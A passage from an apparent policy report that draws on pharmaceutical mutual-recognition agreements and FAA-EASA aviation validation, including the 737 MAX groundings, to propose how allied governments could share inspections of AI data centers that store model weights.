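No counterpart to PIC/S seems to exist for AI data centers. The AI institutes' common methods for testing models would not help an auditor judge how well inspectors examine a building. The four governments would have to write their own indicators, perhaps by adapting the ones for medicines.

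### Recognition one country at a time

The FDA no longer waited to announce all its decisions together. Under the annex, recognition would begin on November 1, 2017, or later if the FDA had not by then finished assessing at least eight authorities that had sent it complete documents. The FDA had recognized exactly eight by that day, those of Austria, Britain, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain and Sweden.

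According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the FDA had recognized 20 of the 28 countries by the end of 2018. It recognized Germany on June 26, 2019, and Slovakia, the last, on July 11. The process had taken almost five years from the first invitation to observe an audit.

Starting with eight countries produced some benefits early, but the order of approval mattered. The FDA inspected more often in Germany than in any other EU country between 2009 and 2018, yet Germany was the second to last to be approved. If Japan has to choose which partner to assess first, it should consider where its companies' models are as well as which inspectorate is easiest to approve.

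The FDA could also recognize an authority for only part of its work. According to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, Malta's recognition for human medicines excludes sterile products, biological products and some highly potent products. Slovakia's covers only chemically made active ingredients for medicines that people swallow, and only from factories that make a single product. Japan could likewise accept Norwegian inspectors' work on guards and passes before accepting their work on the machines that store weights.

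The FDA uses reports of inspections that an authority completed before it was formally recognized, back to a date the FDA sets for each authority. A similar rule would help with data centers, where inspectors may visit each site only once a year and Japan would otherwise have to wait for the next report. The annex also let EU importers stop retesting batches of medicine that an American laboratory had already tested, but only once the FDA had recognized every member state. European companies therefore had a reason to want even the slowest authority approved.

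Some countries have a separate authority for veterinary medicines, so the FDA had to assess a second inspectorate in countries where it had already approved the one for human medicines. It recognized 16 countries for veterinary medicines in May 2023 and nine more by September 2025, and it completed the rest on May 29, 2026. Similarly, a positive assessment of Nkom, the Norwegian authority that supervises data centers, would not cover a separate Norwegian body that tested AI models.

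The agreement now also extends to factories outside both territories. Since October 1, 2025, after a pilot program, EU authorities may decide case by case to rely on an FDA inspection in a third country, such as India, and postpone the visit they would normally make before approving a medicine. The FDA had begun using European inspections in third countries by fiscal year 2024. If British inspectors visited a data center in the Gulf, Japan could likewise rely on their report without promising to accept every such report.

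### How many inspections the agreement saved

The FDA published early results in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (2019), by Abdoo, the agency's official responsible for global policy. The paper reports that over about two years, the FDA deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' information. In the same period, the EU carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA carried out 14 at the EU's.

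The best-known figure is a 25 percent reduction in routine EU inspections in 2019 alone, which the FDA's Office of Pharmaceutical Quality attributed to reliance on partners in its 2019 annual report. The statement is quoted in *FDA's OPQ, OCP tout 2019 highlights in new reports*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, and does not include the number of inspections. According to the news item *MRA*, the agreement covered every member state only from July of that year, so the reduction might have been larger with a full year of recognition.

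The FDA's later counts are less encouraging. The table compares the number of partner inspections the FDA used with the number of quality inspections it did itself, in the United States and abroad. The 2019 figures are from the 2020 quality report, and the 2025 figures are from the latest edition of FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. Most of the others are from RAPS's *FDA's drug quality report notes significant uptick*. RAPS gives 44 partner inspections for 2022, which is probably a misprint for the 144 in Lachman Consultants' *Interesting Facts from Fiscal Year 2023 Report* (2024).

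| Fiscal year | Partner inspections | FDA's own inspections | Partners' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 109 | 1,258 | 8% |
| 2022 | 144 | 522 | 22% |
| 2023 | 190 | 766 | 20% |
| 2024 | 198 | 972 | 17% |
| 2025 | 61 | 1,248 | 5% |

The share was highest in 2022 partly because the FDA was doing few inspections of its own after the pandemic. The sharp drop in 2025 may not be real. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, which goes to Congress, counts 393 recognized partner inspections that year, 368 of them in the EU. That is nearly double the 206 in the previous year's edition, *Inspections of Establishments*, while the FDA's other count fell by more than two thirds. The reports to Congress also cover animal medicines, but that hardly explains the difference, since the two counts almost agreed in 2024.

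A partner's report saves an agency an inspection only if the agency cancels a visit after reading it. Allied governments should agree before they start whether to count reports received, reports read, or visits cancelled. Abdoo mentions that a National Academies committee examined mutual recognition agreements around the world and found a surprising lack of data on how well they work.

For data centers, the assessment could take more staff time than it saves for many years. Suppose Japan would otherwise send five inspectors to Norway for 20 working days a year. That is 100 working days, a little less than half a staff-year. The FDA estimated in 1999 that an assessment would take seven staff-years per country. At that rate, Japan would have to avoid about 15 visits to save as much time as it spent assessing Norway's inspectorate, which would take 15 years with one site and one visit a year.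 If Britain, Japan and Canada shared one assessment, they would reach that point in about five years. The FDA could use one assessment to avoid visits to many factories, but governments with only a few sites to inspect will need a shared or much lighter assessment.

### Why American inspectors still visit Europe

In fiscal year 2025, the FDA made 199 routine and 28 for-cause inspections in the EU, close to the 207 and 27 of the year before. These totals include inspections of medical-device factories, which the agreement doesn't cover. The FDA's quality report gives a total of only 103 quality inspections of human-medicine factories in Europe in 2025, including those by its partners. So more than half of the FDA's 227 inspections must have concerned devices or other products outside that count.

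But the FDA still inspects medicine factories in countries whose inspectors it has recognized. *Why does the FDA inspect in EU despite the MRA?* reports 117 drug inspections in the EU in fiscal year 2021 and 169 in 2022, based on the agency's public database. The agreement excludes human blood and tissues, and the two sides have not yet added human vaccines. Either side may also reject an inspection report if it contains serious inconsistencies, or if a medicine already on sale turns out to be defective. Both sides kept the right to do their own inspections, though they expect to use it only in exceptional cases.

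Another reason is that the FDA's decisions about capability cover only routine inspections, although the annex allows one side to ask the other to carry out pre-approval inspections. The two sides began work in 2019 on including pre-approval inspections, then put it on hold during the pandemic.

The FDA says it must tailor a pre-approval inspection to the application. Its inspectors check that the company's data are authentic and that the factory can make this particular medicine consistently, and the agency must decide by a fixed deadline. A routine European report from the previous spring might show that the factory is clean and well run without mentioning the new production line.

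Such a report can still help the FDA decide whether it needs to visit. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA used a record 69 partner inspections to evaluate factories for pending applications. It also studied nearly 10,000 applications and supplements that required a factory assessment. Problems at a factory held up about 12 percent of them, and in more than half of those cases the factory already had a bad inspection result or was likely to get one. So a routine inspection can reveal many of the problems that would block a particular product.

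An inspection of the Norwegian site raises the same two kinds of question. A routine visit covers things like passes, the chip count and the outgoing connection, and its findings are useful to the bank, the insurer and the AI developer. But they don't show whether the developer is ready to begin a particular training run in June.

Inspectors would have to look at that run separately. They would check which chips the developer has reserved, where it will store copies of the unfinished model, who can read them, and whether the separation from other tenants will hold while the run uses most of the hall. The inspection would also have to fit the developer's schedule, because leaving tens of thousands of chips idle is expensive.

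The four governments could therefore recognize routine visits first and let Britain decide whether to examine its developer's run. British officials would start with the latest Norwegian report. If it showed that the storage machines and the separation between tenants were sound, the officials might need only documents from the developer. If the run required new equipment, they could ask Norway to inspect it, or they could send their own team.

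### Would today's AI bodies qualify?

The FDA's test is harder for AI institutes to pass than for medicines authorities. The first difficulty is legal power. US law lets the FDA enter a factory at reasonable times and inspect it. UK AISI has no such right, so a developer that expected a bad result could refuse an inspection. The 1998 criteria for medicines required legal access to factories and an effective response to companies that refused entry. Nkom is closer to meeting these requirements because it already supervises data-center security.

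Experts often work outside the bodies that have the legal power to inspect. In their opinion article *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin describe this problem in China, where many of the most experienced specialists work in research institutes that can't demand access to a company's best models or inspect its records. Allied governments have a similar division between institutes that understand models and authorities that can enter buildings. One solution is a joint team under the authority with the legal power. A partner would then have to assess both the institute and the authority.

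Staff are harder to judge. A specialist who tests models may never have examined a door-access system, and a telecommunications inspector may never have seen how a developer stores weights. The FDA could watch inspectors at many ordinary factories, but Norway may have only one frontier compute facility where partners could watch its inspectors work. Partners could instead test the team by hiding 20 faults in a practice hall, such as a working pass that belongs to nobody or an undeclared cable. If the team found 17, its true success rate would probably lie between 62 and 97 percent. That range is wide, but it is better evidence than two observed visits without a mistake.

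The United States has far more AI models to examine than Britain, but its testing body has a much smaller budget. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, at $15 million and UK AISI's at almost $90 million. They add that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

These sums pay mainly for work on models, so they do not show which body could inspect a data center. The FDA's spending gives a rough idea of what inspections cost. In fiscal year 2024, the FDA spent about $96 million, not counting industry fees, on routine inspections of 1,031 foreign drug and device factories, or about $93,000 each. If a data-center inspection cost ten times as much, 16 of them would cost about $15 million, which is all of CAISSI's budget but only a sixth of UK AISI's. Either government could afford this, but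 it would need to provide new money or give up some model testing.

Independence is a problem even for a well-funded institute. If it depends on a developer's goodwill to test the next model, it has a reason to avoid a damaging report on the last one. A legal right of entry would reduce this dependence. Staff may also have worked for the developers they examine, or hope to. Rules on share ownership, past employers and later jobs would help limit these conflicts of interest, and a partner could check the rules from documents, as the FDA did.

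### The host state's interest in a good result

Those rules deal with the interests of individual inspectors. Norway's government has an interest of its own, because the data center brings investment, tax revenue and perhaps influence over AI. If Norwegian inspectors found the site unsafe, their report might drive away the British developer and discourage the next investor. A minister could make such a report less likely without bribing anyone, by delaying a visit, cutting the inspectorate's budget or appointing a director who avoids trouble.

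Medicines regulators face the same conflict of interest. Germany, Italy, France and Britain accounted for just over half of the EU's medicine production in 2018, and all four had an interest in keeping their factories open. The FDA recognized their inspectorates anyway, after checking that each country's protections against conflicts of interest were similar to its own.

The available data don't show whether regulators are more lenient with factories at home. In fiscal year 2025, 21.6 percent of inspections in the United States led to the FDA's most serious classification, compared with 18 percent worldwide, so American factories didn't get better results. But the FDA chooses factories partly by risk, and it isn't responsible for attracting investment. In Europe, where the results include partners' inspections, both completely clean results and the most serious classifications were less common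 than worldwide.

The comparison with medicines is less reassuring for data centers, partly because a single data center can make up much more of a country's industry. Lachman Consultants count 195 German factories that supplied the US market in fiscal year 2023, and the German authorities could close one without endangering the whole industry. Norway might have only one frontier compute facility, and closing it would be a national political issue.

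Lax inspection is also easier to detect in medicines factories than in data centers. The FDA received 4,059 initial alerts from companies about quality problems in fiscal year 2025, along with more than 12,000 reports from patients, health workers and others. If a country's inspectors regularly approved bad factories, some of those factories' products would probably appear in such reports. The theft of model weights may produce no similar reports, so a negligent data-center inspectorate could go unnoticed for years.

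German patients take medicines from German factories, so the German government has a strong reason to want honest inspections. Norwegians would benefit less directly from protecting a British company's model, though they too could suffer if criminals stole it and used it for cyberattacks.

Partners could therefore examine the Norwegian government's role as well as the inspectors' competence. They could ask whether the ministry that recruits data-center investors also controls the inspectorate's budget, who can dismiss its director, and whether a minister can see or change a report before the partners receive it. Norway could address part of this concern by giving the director a fixed term and funding inspections through a fee that every large operator must pay.

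Inspections in third countries suggest another remedy. An American inspector in an Indian factory has no local investment to protect, and neither would a Canadian inspector in Norway. Norwegian officials would find it harder to soften the findings if one member of their team came from a partner government and could send a separate report to all four governments. Britain would be less suitable for this role because the main tenant is British.

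## Deciding how much of a partner's work to recheck: aviation safety agreements

Even if Japan trusts Norway's inspectors, it must still decide how closely to check each report they send. Recognition saves no work if Japan rechecks everything, but without any rechecking Japan will accept whatever errors the Norwegians missed. Aviation authorities make this choice whenever a manufacturer sells a new aircraft abroad, and the United States and the European Union have written down in detail how they do it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners later crashed within five months of each other, severely testing authorities' trust in their partners' work.

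### One aircraft, two approvals

A *type certificate* is an authority's approval of an aircraft's design. The manufacturer and the authority first settle which safety rules apply, including any exemptions and special conditions for unusual features. The manufacturer then shows through calculations, ground tests and test flights that the design meets each rule, and the authority checks this work. If the manufacturer later makes a substantial change, the authority amends the certificate. Another company that wants to modify the aircraft, for example by adding a satellite antenna, needs a supplemental certificate.

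The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft designs, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies European ones. To sell an aircraft on the other side of the Atlantic, the manufacturer also needs the second agency's approval. The second agency's partial check of the first agency's approval is called *validation*. The two agencies typically don't fully repeat each other's certification, according to AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017).

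The United States and the European Community signed their agreement in June 2008, and it took effect on May 1, 2011, according to the European Union (2018). Under the FAA's *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community*, each side accepts the other's findings and approvals on terms set out in annexes, but does not generally accept the other's rules. EASA therefore checks an Airbus design against European rules and, on the FAA's behalf, against American ones. The European Commission found this model unattainable in other kinds of trade. It works better in aviation, probably because the two sets of rules are already so close that officials can list the important differences.

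### Three routes to the second approval

FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, now in its seventh revision, contains the sorting rule. It works in four steps:

1. The applicant classifies the project as "Basic" or "Non-Basic", and the home authority, the one certifying the design, checks the classification.
2. If a change is Basic and needs no new or revised certificate, the second authority accepts it automatically. Nobody has to apply.
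3. If a project is Basic but needs a certificate, it goes through *streamlined validation*. The second authority makes sure that the application is complete, accepts the home authority's statement that the design meets its rules, and issues its own certificate.
4. If a project is Non-Basic, it goes through *technical validation*, in which the second authority may examine the features that made it Non-Basic.

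The FAA's *Annex 1 Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* limits how much work the second authority may do on each route.

| Route | Example | What the second authority does | Limit on its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | A minor change, such as a new reading light | Nothing beforehand, but it audits a sample each year | No application and no fee |
| Streamlined validation | An extra model of an approved aircraft, with no unusual features | Checks the paperwork and issues a certificate | 4 hours for a change, 8 for a new type |
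| Technical validation | A new airliner | Examines selected features | 25 percent of the steps in a full certification |

Streamlined validation must take no more than 15 working days for a change and 20 for a new type. Corresponding fee limits take effect only after a joint board confirms that both agencies have reduced their work to this level. Neither agency can then charge for a full check while promising a partial one.

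### What leads to a deeper check

Almost every new type of aircraft is Non-Basic, although simple piston engines and propellers can be Basic. A major change to an existing design is Non-Basic if it meets any one of ten criteria.

Several of the criteria concern novelty. A project is Non-Basic if it uses technology that is new to the second authority, uses familiar technology in a way that calls its assumptions into question, or relies on a new method of showing that the design meets a rule. A new exemption or special condition also makes a project Non-Basic. "New" means new to the authority as a whole, so an engineer can't demand a deeper check just because he hasn't seen the technology.

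Other criteria concern safety. Each authority publishes a list of "safety emphasis items" for each class of product. An item may be listed because accident and incident data indicate a risk, or because the authority is already acting on a known hazard. The list also covers rules that the two authorities interpret so differently that safety could suffer, and the second authority may check these itself. It normally leaves differences that both understand well to the home authority. The agencies revise the lists often and try to shorten them.

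In a technical validation, the second authority writes a work plan naming the features it will examine. Its pilots may fly the aircraft to become familiar with it, but not to repeat the home authority's tests. To review a test report, its team must give a reason and get its own management's approval. The home authority checks everything else for both sides. If the second authority goes beyond the criteria, the home authority can dispute the plan, first between project managers and then at higher levels.

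The home authority decides which route a project takes. The second authority must follow that classification even if it disagrees, and can raise the matter only in a later audit. An audit normally doesn't reopen an approval unless it reveals an unsafe condition. This speeds up approvals but relies on the home authority to recognize what is unusual about a design.

### How the agencies maintain their confidence

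Managers from both agencies sit on the Certification Oversight Board, which runs the procedures and settles technical disputes. Every year it reviews how many projects each agency validated, how long they took and, for Non-Basic projects, how many hours the second authority spent. The FAA and the European Commission jointly chair the Bilateral Oversight Board, which sits above it. Each side has one vote, and decisions are by consensus. This board can amend the annexes without a new treaty, and has done so several times.

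Before they began accepting each other's work, the agencies demonstrated their systems to each other in what the agreement calls confidence-building activities. They now exchange audit reports, may take part in each other's internal audits, and must report changes in their powers, organization or rules. If one agency doubts the other's competence, the two first agree on a plan to correct the problem.

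The United States also limits its agreements on aircraft approval to countries that already have an aircraft manufacturing industry, according to an FAA statement quoted by ARSA, a trade association for repair stations, in *FAA, EASA Publish TIP 7 & Update AIR Contacts*. This requirement is separate from the U.S. ratings of whole countries' aviation oversight. Officials in countries that meet it have had aircraft to practice on. An equally strict rule for data centers would exclude any ally with no large AI site of its own, so few partners would qualify at first.

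The FAA authorizes some employees of aircraft manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. When the agreement took effect, each side recognized the other's existing system of delegation and gave findings made under that system the same validity as an official's. By accepting the FAA's work, Europe also accepted work that Boeing's employees had done for the FAA.

### Repair stations, the closest parallel to a data center

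Aircraft approvals mostly concern designs. But inspectors of repair stations, which maintain aircraft or their parts, examine a working site with staff, tools and records, as data-center inspectors would. Starting in 1996, the United States made agreements with individual European countries, first France, Germany and Ireland, under which authorities accepted each other's inspection findings. The EU agreement later replaced these agreements.

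Under the FAA's *Annex 2 Maintenance*, a French workshop that wants to maintain aircraft registered in the United States needs an FAA certificate but not an FAA inspection. The French authority reviews the workshop's application, inspects the workshop and sends the FAA a report with a signed recommendation. The FAA then issues a certificate, which cannot cover more kinds of work than the French approval. It renews the certificate after 12 months and then every 24 months, again on the French authority's recommendation.

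The French inspectors don't have to apply the whole American rulebook, because officials compared the two systems and listed the significant differences as "special conditions". For example, a European workshop must report defects to the FAA and make sure the people who approve finished work can read, write and understand English. An American workshop must include human factors in its training and have covered hangars for major maintenance. Norwegian data-center inspectors could similarly use one common checklist with a short supplement for each partner, instead of four national checklists.

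The FAA may still inspect a sample of workshops together with European officials, and either agency may inspect a workshop independently if it has a specific safety concern. According to *EASA FAQs*, which dates from the agreement's first years, each national authority could expect an FAA sampling visit at least every 18 months. *U.S.-EU MAG* (2024), the FAA and EASA's detailed guidance for these inspections, added a risk-management process for choosing what to sample.

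These safeguards were weaker in practice than on paper. In the agreement's early years, the FAA could not fully evaluate the European authorities, partly because of gaps in its inspectors' training and in its data. A right to sample is of little use to a recognizing state that has not trained people to use it, so Japan would need to keep a few inspectors working regularly on inspections even if it accepted most Norwegian reports.

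American repair stations with European approval must now have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks. Broderick reports in *For Many U.S. MRO Shops, Safety Management Systems Are No Longer Optional* that an oversight board decision codified this significant change. On June 20, 2024, ARSA noted the publication of guidance containing the requirement. The home authority can add this kind of requirement to its normal inspection, so tighter rules need not mean more visits.

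### What foreign authorities accepted with the 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in the 1960s and approved the MAX version in March 2017 as a change to that design. EASA validated it later that month and Canada did so the same year, both relying largely on the FAA's findings. These approvals came before the agencies signed Revision 6 of their procedures in September 2017, so the revision's wider automatic acceptance can't explain what went wrong with the MAX.

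The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which made it handle differently when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabilizer much farther. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots' manuals didn't explain MCAS.

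On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told pilots how to respond. Foreign authorities followed, and the aircraft kept flying. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157.

### The groundings of March 2019

China grounded the MAX on March 11. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU stopped flights on March 12. That day the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft, and that no other authority had given it data that would justify doing so. Canada acted on March 13, citing new satellite tracking data, and the United States followed a few hours later.

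Other authorities normally look first to the one that certified the design, because it has the most information, but in this case that authority, the FAA, was among the last to act. The foreign authorities mostly had no better evidence than the FAA, but after two similar crashes of a new aircraft, they were less willing to wait for an explanation.

The US-EU agreement allowed this, because either side may immediately take whatever measures safety requires if it informs the other within 15 days. The agreement also has a slower procedure for a side that wants to stop accepting the other's findings, which requires consultations and then 30 days' notice. Approvals already given stay valid under that procedure, so it could not have been used to ground the MAX. An agreement on data centers would also need a fast route, so that Japan could tell a Japanese bank to move its models out of a Norwegian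 site the same day.

### What the joint review found

In April 2019 the FAA asked experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of the EU, Canada, Japan and China, to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident-investigation board, led this Joint Authorities Technical Review, which reported in October 2019.

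The group found that the documents Boeing gave the FAA never presented MCAS as one complete function. Information about it was divided among different groups of officials, who had trouble seeing what the whole system could do. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees and was too little involved to judge the results well. Assumptions about how quickly pilots would react had not been examined closely enough. The reviewers also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some employees who worked on the FAA's behalf.

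The group concluded that the FAA would probably have required an *issue paper*, a document it uses to work through unusual features, if its specialists had known the details. Under the current US-EU procedures, the home authority sends the second authority a list of these papers with every Non-Basic application. EASA could not have found MCAS on such a list, because the FAA had not written a paper about it. A rule that sorts applications by novelty fails if the first authority doesn't recognize something as new.

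### What Europe and Canada checked for themselves

In April 2019 EASA told the FAA that it would itself approve Boeing's repairs to the MAX, delegating none of that work to the FAA. It also insisted on a broader review of the design, a sufficient understanding of both accidents, and adequate training for pilots. Its review began with MCAS but extended to the rest of the flight controls and to how crews would handle failures. Canadian pilots flew the modified aircraft in August 2020, and EASA pilots flew it in September.

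The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again on November 18, 2020. Canada waited until January 20, 2021, and EASA until January 27. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once per event.

The extra checks led to different rules. Europe and Canada allowed pilots to switch off a warning that violently shakes the control column if a false signal had triggered it. EASA also temporarily banned autopilot use on certain high-precision approaches. These differences were small compared with the changes everyone agreed on, but they show that authorities reviewing the same design and accidents can reach different decisions.

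### How validation changed

EASA announced that it would do more of its own checks on safety-critical parts of American designs. In January 2021 Boeing postponed the first delivery of its 777X airliner to late 2023, partly because of what it expected certification authorities worldwide to require. It also planned changes to the aircraft's flight-control electronics. A US law enacted in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command.

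The written procedures have changed less than the practice. Aviation Today's *EASA, FAA Sign Reach Milestone in Validation Improvement Road Map* (2017) reports that Revision 6 extended acceptance to all repair designs and removed the last restrictions on accepting standard equipment. FAA and EASA amended that revision in June 2018 and April 2019, according to their *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (2019). Under Revision 7, in force since November 2023, the second authority is still to rely on the first as far as possible, but a link to an earlier accident involving similar features is listed as a good reason to review test reports.

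An amendment to Revision 7 of FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* took effect on June 10, 2025. The amended version, which Aviation Week's *U.S.-EU Safety Pact Revision Changes Parts Acceptance Rules* calls Revision 7.1, was the newest listed in the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* in January 2026. The amendment keeps the criteria for Basic and Non-Basic projects, but it relaxes the paperwork for some parts and lets EASA use a simpler process for modifications on certain small used aircraft imported from the United States. After the 737 MAX crashes, the two agencies kept their system of graded checks and continued to make routine acceptance easier, while EASA looked harder at the most critical features.

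### Did recognition fail or work?

On one reading, recognition spread one authority's error. That authority misunderstood a system on the Boeing 737 MAX, and others approved the aircraft without discovering the mistake. When the United States grounded the MAX, 59 airlines worldwide were flying 387 of the aircraft.

On the other reading, the right to recheck worked as intended. Dozens of governments stopped flights without waiting for the FAA, and Europe and Canada then did their own reviews of the repairs and set extra conditions.

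Both readings are correct, the first about 2017, when recognition let the flaw through, and the second about 2019, when the retained right limited the damage. But the months after the Lion Air crash count against the second reading, because every foreign authority could have grounded the aircraft or reopened its approval, and all of them followed the FAA's lead until a second crash killed another 157 people. A right to recheck helps only if a government has the information and the will to use it.

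A deeper European check in 2017 might still have missed the flaw. EASA would have started from the same scattered documents. It would have needed to ask Boeing for a complete description of every system that could move the aircraft without the pilots, and a second team asks for that kind of thing only if someone has told it where to look.

### A sorting rule for data centers

The four governments in the invented case could accept routine sites based on paperwork, partly recheck new designs and first-of-a-kind security systems, and jointly inspect sites that hold the most dangerous models. Acceptance would still cover only the checks in their agreement, such as counting sampled chips and comparing passes with the staff list.

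Officials would ask two questions, starting with the most serious:

1. Does the site hold the weights of a model on the governments' list of the most dangerous ones, or will it within the next year? If so, inspectors from at least two of the governments visit together.
2. If not, does the site have any of the features in the table below? If so, each recognizing state may recheck those features and accepts the rest.

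A site with neither gets a paper review, in which the recognizing states read the Norwegian report, confirm that it is complete and accept its findings without a visit.

| What leads to a deeper check in aviation | What could do so at a data center |
|---|---|
| Technology new to the second authority | Doors that identify staff by the way they walk |
| Familiar technology in an unusual role | An office camera system that now also guards the room with the weights |
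| A new way to show that a design meets a rule | Remote sensors in place of an inspector's visit |
| A new exemption | A required check that Norway has waived |
| An item on the safety emphasis list | Any system that controls who can copy weights |
| A link to an earlier safety problem | A lock or network device that intruders have defeated elsewhere |
| Rules that the two sides interpret differently | Japan counts remote contractors as staff who need vetting, and Norway does not |

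The British developer trains frontier models at the Norwegian site, so the site would probably belong in the joint group. If the operator built a second hall of the same design elsewhere and rented it only to the bank and the insurer, that hall could go on the paper route. If the operator installed the new doors there, Japanese officials could test the doors without recounting the chips.

Governments will find it harder to agree on the list of dangerous models than on the list of features. They could base it on tests of what a model can do, but two institutes may get different results from the same model. The amount of computation used in training is easier to measure but is a less reliable sign of danger. Until the tests improve, it would be safer to treat a model as dangerous when there is doubt.

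Joint inspection has a rough counterpart in aviation. If the manufacturer and both agencies agree, the agencies can certify an aircraft jointly, which suits products with important parts designed on both sides of the Atlantic. The second agency can also validate a design while the first is still certifying it, so the manufacturer learns of extra requirements before finishing the aircraft. Data-center inspectors should start early too, because it's much cheaper to move a wall or a cable on a drawing than in a hall full of running chips.

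### Who sorts the sites

In aviation, the home authority alone decides which route to use, but Norway should not do the same for its own sites. It could propose a route, send the other governments a short description of the site's security systems, and give them ten working days to respond. Any of them could move the site to a stricter route, but they would all have to agree to move it to a more lenient one. This process would take little time for a few dozen data centers, though it would be unworkable for the thousands of aircraft changes made each year.

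The MAX case suggests that the operator should also describe each security system as a whole, including what it does when a sensor or connection fails, and report any later change to all four governments at once. Otherwise Norway might receive the description of a door system in one document and its emergency override in another, and nobody would notice that cutting the power unlocks the room with the weights.

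### How much work sorting would save

Suppose the allies have ten sites outside Britain, Japan and Canada, and a full inspection takes 20 working days. If each of these three governments fully inspected every site, they would spend 10 × 3 × 20 = 600 days. Now suppose each government spends one day reading a report on each of six routine sites, five days partially rechecking each of three sites with new features, and 20 days on a joint inspection of the one site that holds dangerous models. Together they would spend 18 days on the routine sites, 45 on the sites with new features and 60 on the joint inspection. The total would be 123 days, about a fifth of the original figure, and the joint inspection would account for almost half of those 123 days.

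The result depends heavily on the mix of sites. Frontier compute facilities are the most likely to hold dangerous models, and if all ten belonged in the joint group, the three governments would save no inspection days. The operators would still benefit, because each would receive one inspection team instead of several. Sorting therefore saves governments the most work if the agreement also covers ordinary large data centers.

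### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Aviation authorities have broadly similar rules and decades of accident data, which they use in part to choose their safety emphasis items. Nobody has comparable data on thefts of model weights, so the features in the table above are educated guesses. An aviation authority that accepts a routine change to an airliner also knows that thousands of similar changes caused no trouble, while the first governments to accept a data center based on paperwork would have no such history.

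Failures are also much easier to see in aviation. Two crashes in five months revealed the weakness in the MAX, but Japan would have no reason to tighten its sorting rule if thefts of model weights went undetected.

Unlike aircraft faults, thieves can choose their targets according to how closely each is checked. If they learned that inspectors visit some sites less often, they would prefer those sites, perhaps as a way into the networks of better-protected ones. Governments should therefore also recheck some routine sites at random, so that operators cannot count on being reviewed only on paper. If governments picked 2 of 20 sites each year, each site would have a 10 percent chance of a recheck in any one year and a 41 percent chance of at least one over five years.

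Finally, a type certificate covers every aircraft built to the same design, sometimes thousands of them. But two data centers built to the same plans can have different guards, tenants and passwords. Approving the first building could shorten the inspection of the second one's walls and wiring, but inspectors would still have to examine the people and software at each site.

These differences are reasons to begin with deeper checks than aviation now uses. The FAA and EASA had worked under their agreement for more than six years before signing the revision that removed the last restrictions on standard equipment. Allied governments could likewise place every new site on one of the two stricter routes for the first few years, record which rechecks found something the first inspectors had missed, and drop the ones that never did.

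## Sharing reports and admitting inspectors without exposing secrets

Japanese officials have to either read the Norwegian inspection report or walk through the Norwegian data hall in a joint inspection. To judge the finding about former employees' passes, they need to know how many passes still worked, which doors they opened and how the inspectors found them. The same details would be useful to a thief. The report also names the tenants, whose contracts may be confidential, and it may describe how the operator connects and cools its machines, which would be valuable information to competitors.

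Some of these secrets lose their value quickly. Eleven working passes are useless to a thief once the operator has cancelled them, so Norway could tell its partners at once that it had found a serious fault in access control and send the details after the repair. But the location of the room with the weights and the design of the network may stay the same for years.

### Who has to agree

Norway has to agree to share the report because its inspectors wrote it and Norwegian secrecy law may cover parts of it. The operator has a say because the report describes its building and designs. The tenants also have a say, because the British developer controls some of the security that inspectors examine and the Japanese bank may owe its customers confidentiality.

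The United States, as the operator's home state, may also have to consent. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner technical information about controlled equipment can count as an export, even outside the United States. An inspection report might therefore need a US license if it describes the servers in enough detail, but not if it only lists door locks.

If all these parties could refuse after the inspection, the operator could block the reports that partner governments most need to see. It would be better to settle consent beforehand. Norwegian law could make sharing with named governments a condition of running a large data center, and the operator could put the same condition in its tenants' contracts. The United States could say in advance which technical details need a license, so that inspectors can leave them out or put them in a separate annex.

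### How medicines regulators share trade secrets

Inspection reports on medicine factories also contain trade secrets, and for years this made the exchange of reports between the United States and Europe one-sided. From 2003 the EU sent the FDA complete reports, but the FDA would not share trade secrets without the company's permission, according to FDAnews' *FDA, EMA Agree to Expanded Sharing of Inspection Information*. It blacked them out instead. *Another Brick in the Wall* (Schwartz, 2017) reports that the redacted copies were of limited use to European regulators deciding whether to act against an American factory.

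Congress removed the need for the company's permission in 2012. Under the provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA may send a foreign government trade secrets from an inspection on four conditions:

1. The FDA's commissioner certifies that the government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. The commissioner can't delegate this decision.
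2. The government promises in writing not to disclose the information unless the company gives written permission or the United States declares a relevant public health emergency.
3. The FDA reasonably believes, or the written agreement establishes, that the government has the authority to obtain the information in some other way.
4. The government agrees to use the information only for civil regulatory purposes.

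The last two conditions do not apply if the FDA has reasonable grounds to believe that a medicine will probably cause serious harm or death. The FDA may then share other trade secrets to alert a certified government or as part of an investigation.

The same law lets the FDA refuse public requests for drug inspection information that a foreign government supplied in confidence under a written agreement. The two governments choose how long this protection lasts. If they set no date, it ends after 36 months, although other legal exemptions may still apply. The law does not authorize the FDA to withhold the information from Congress or from a court that orders its release.

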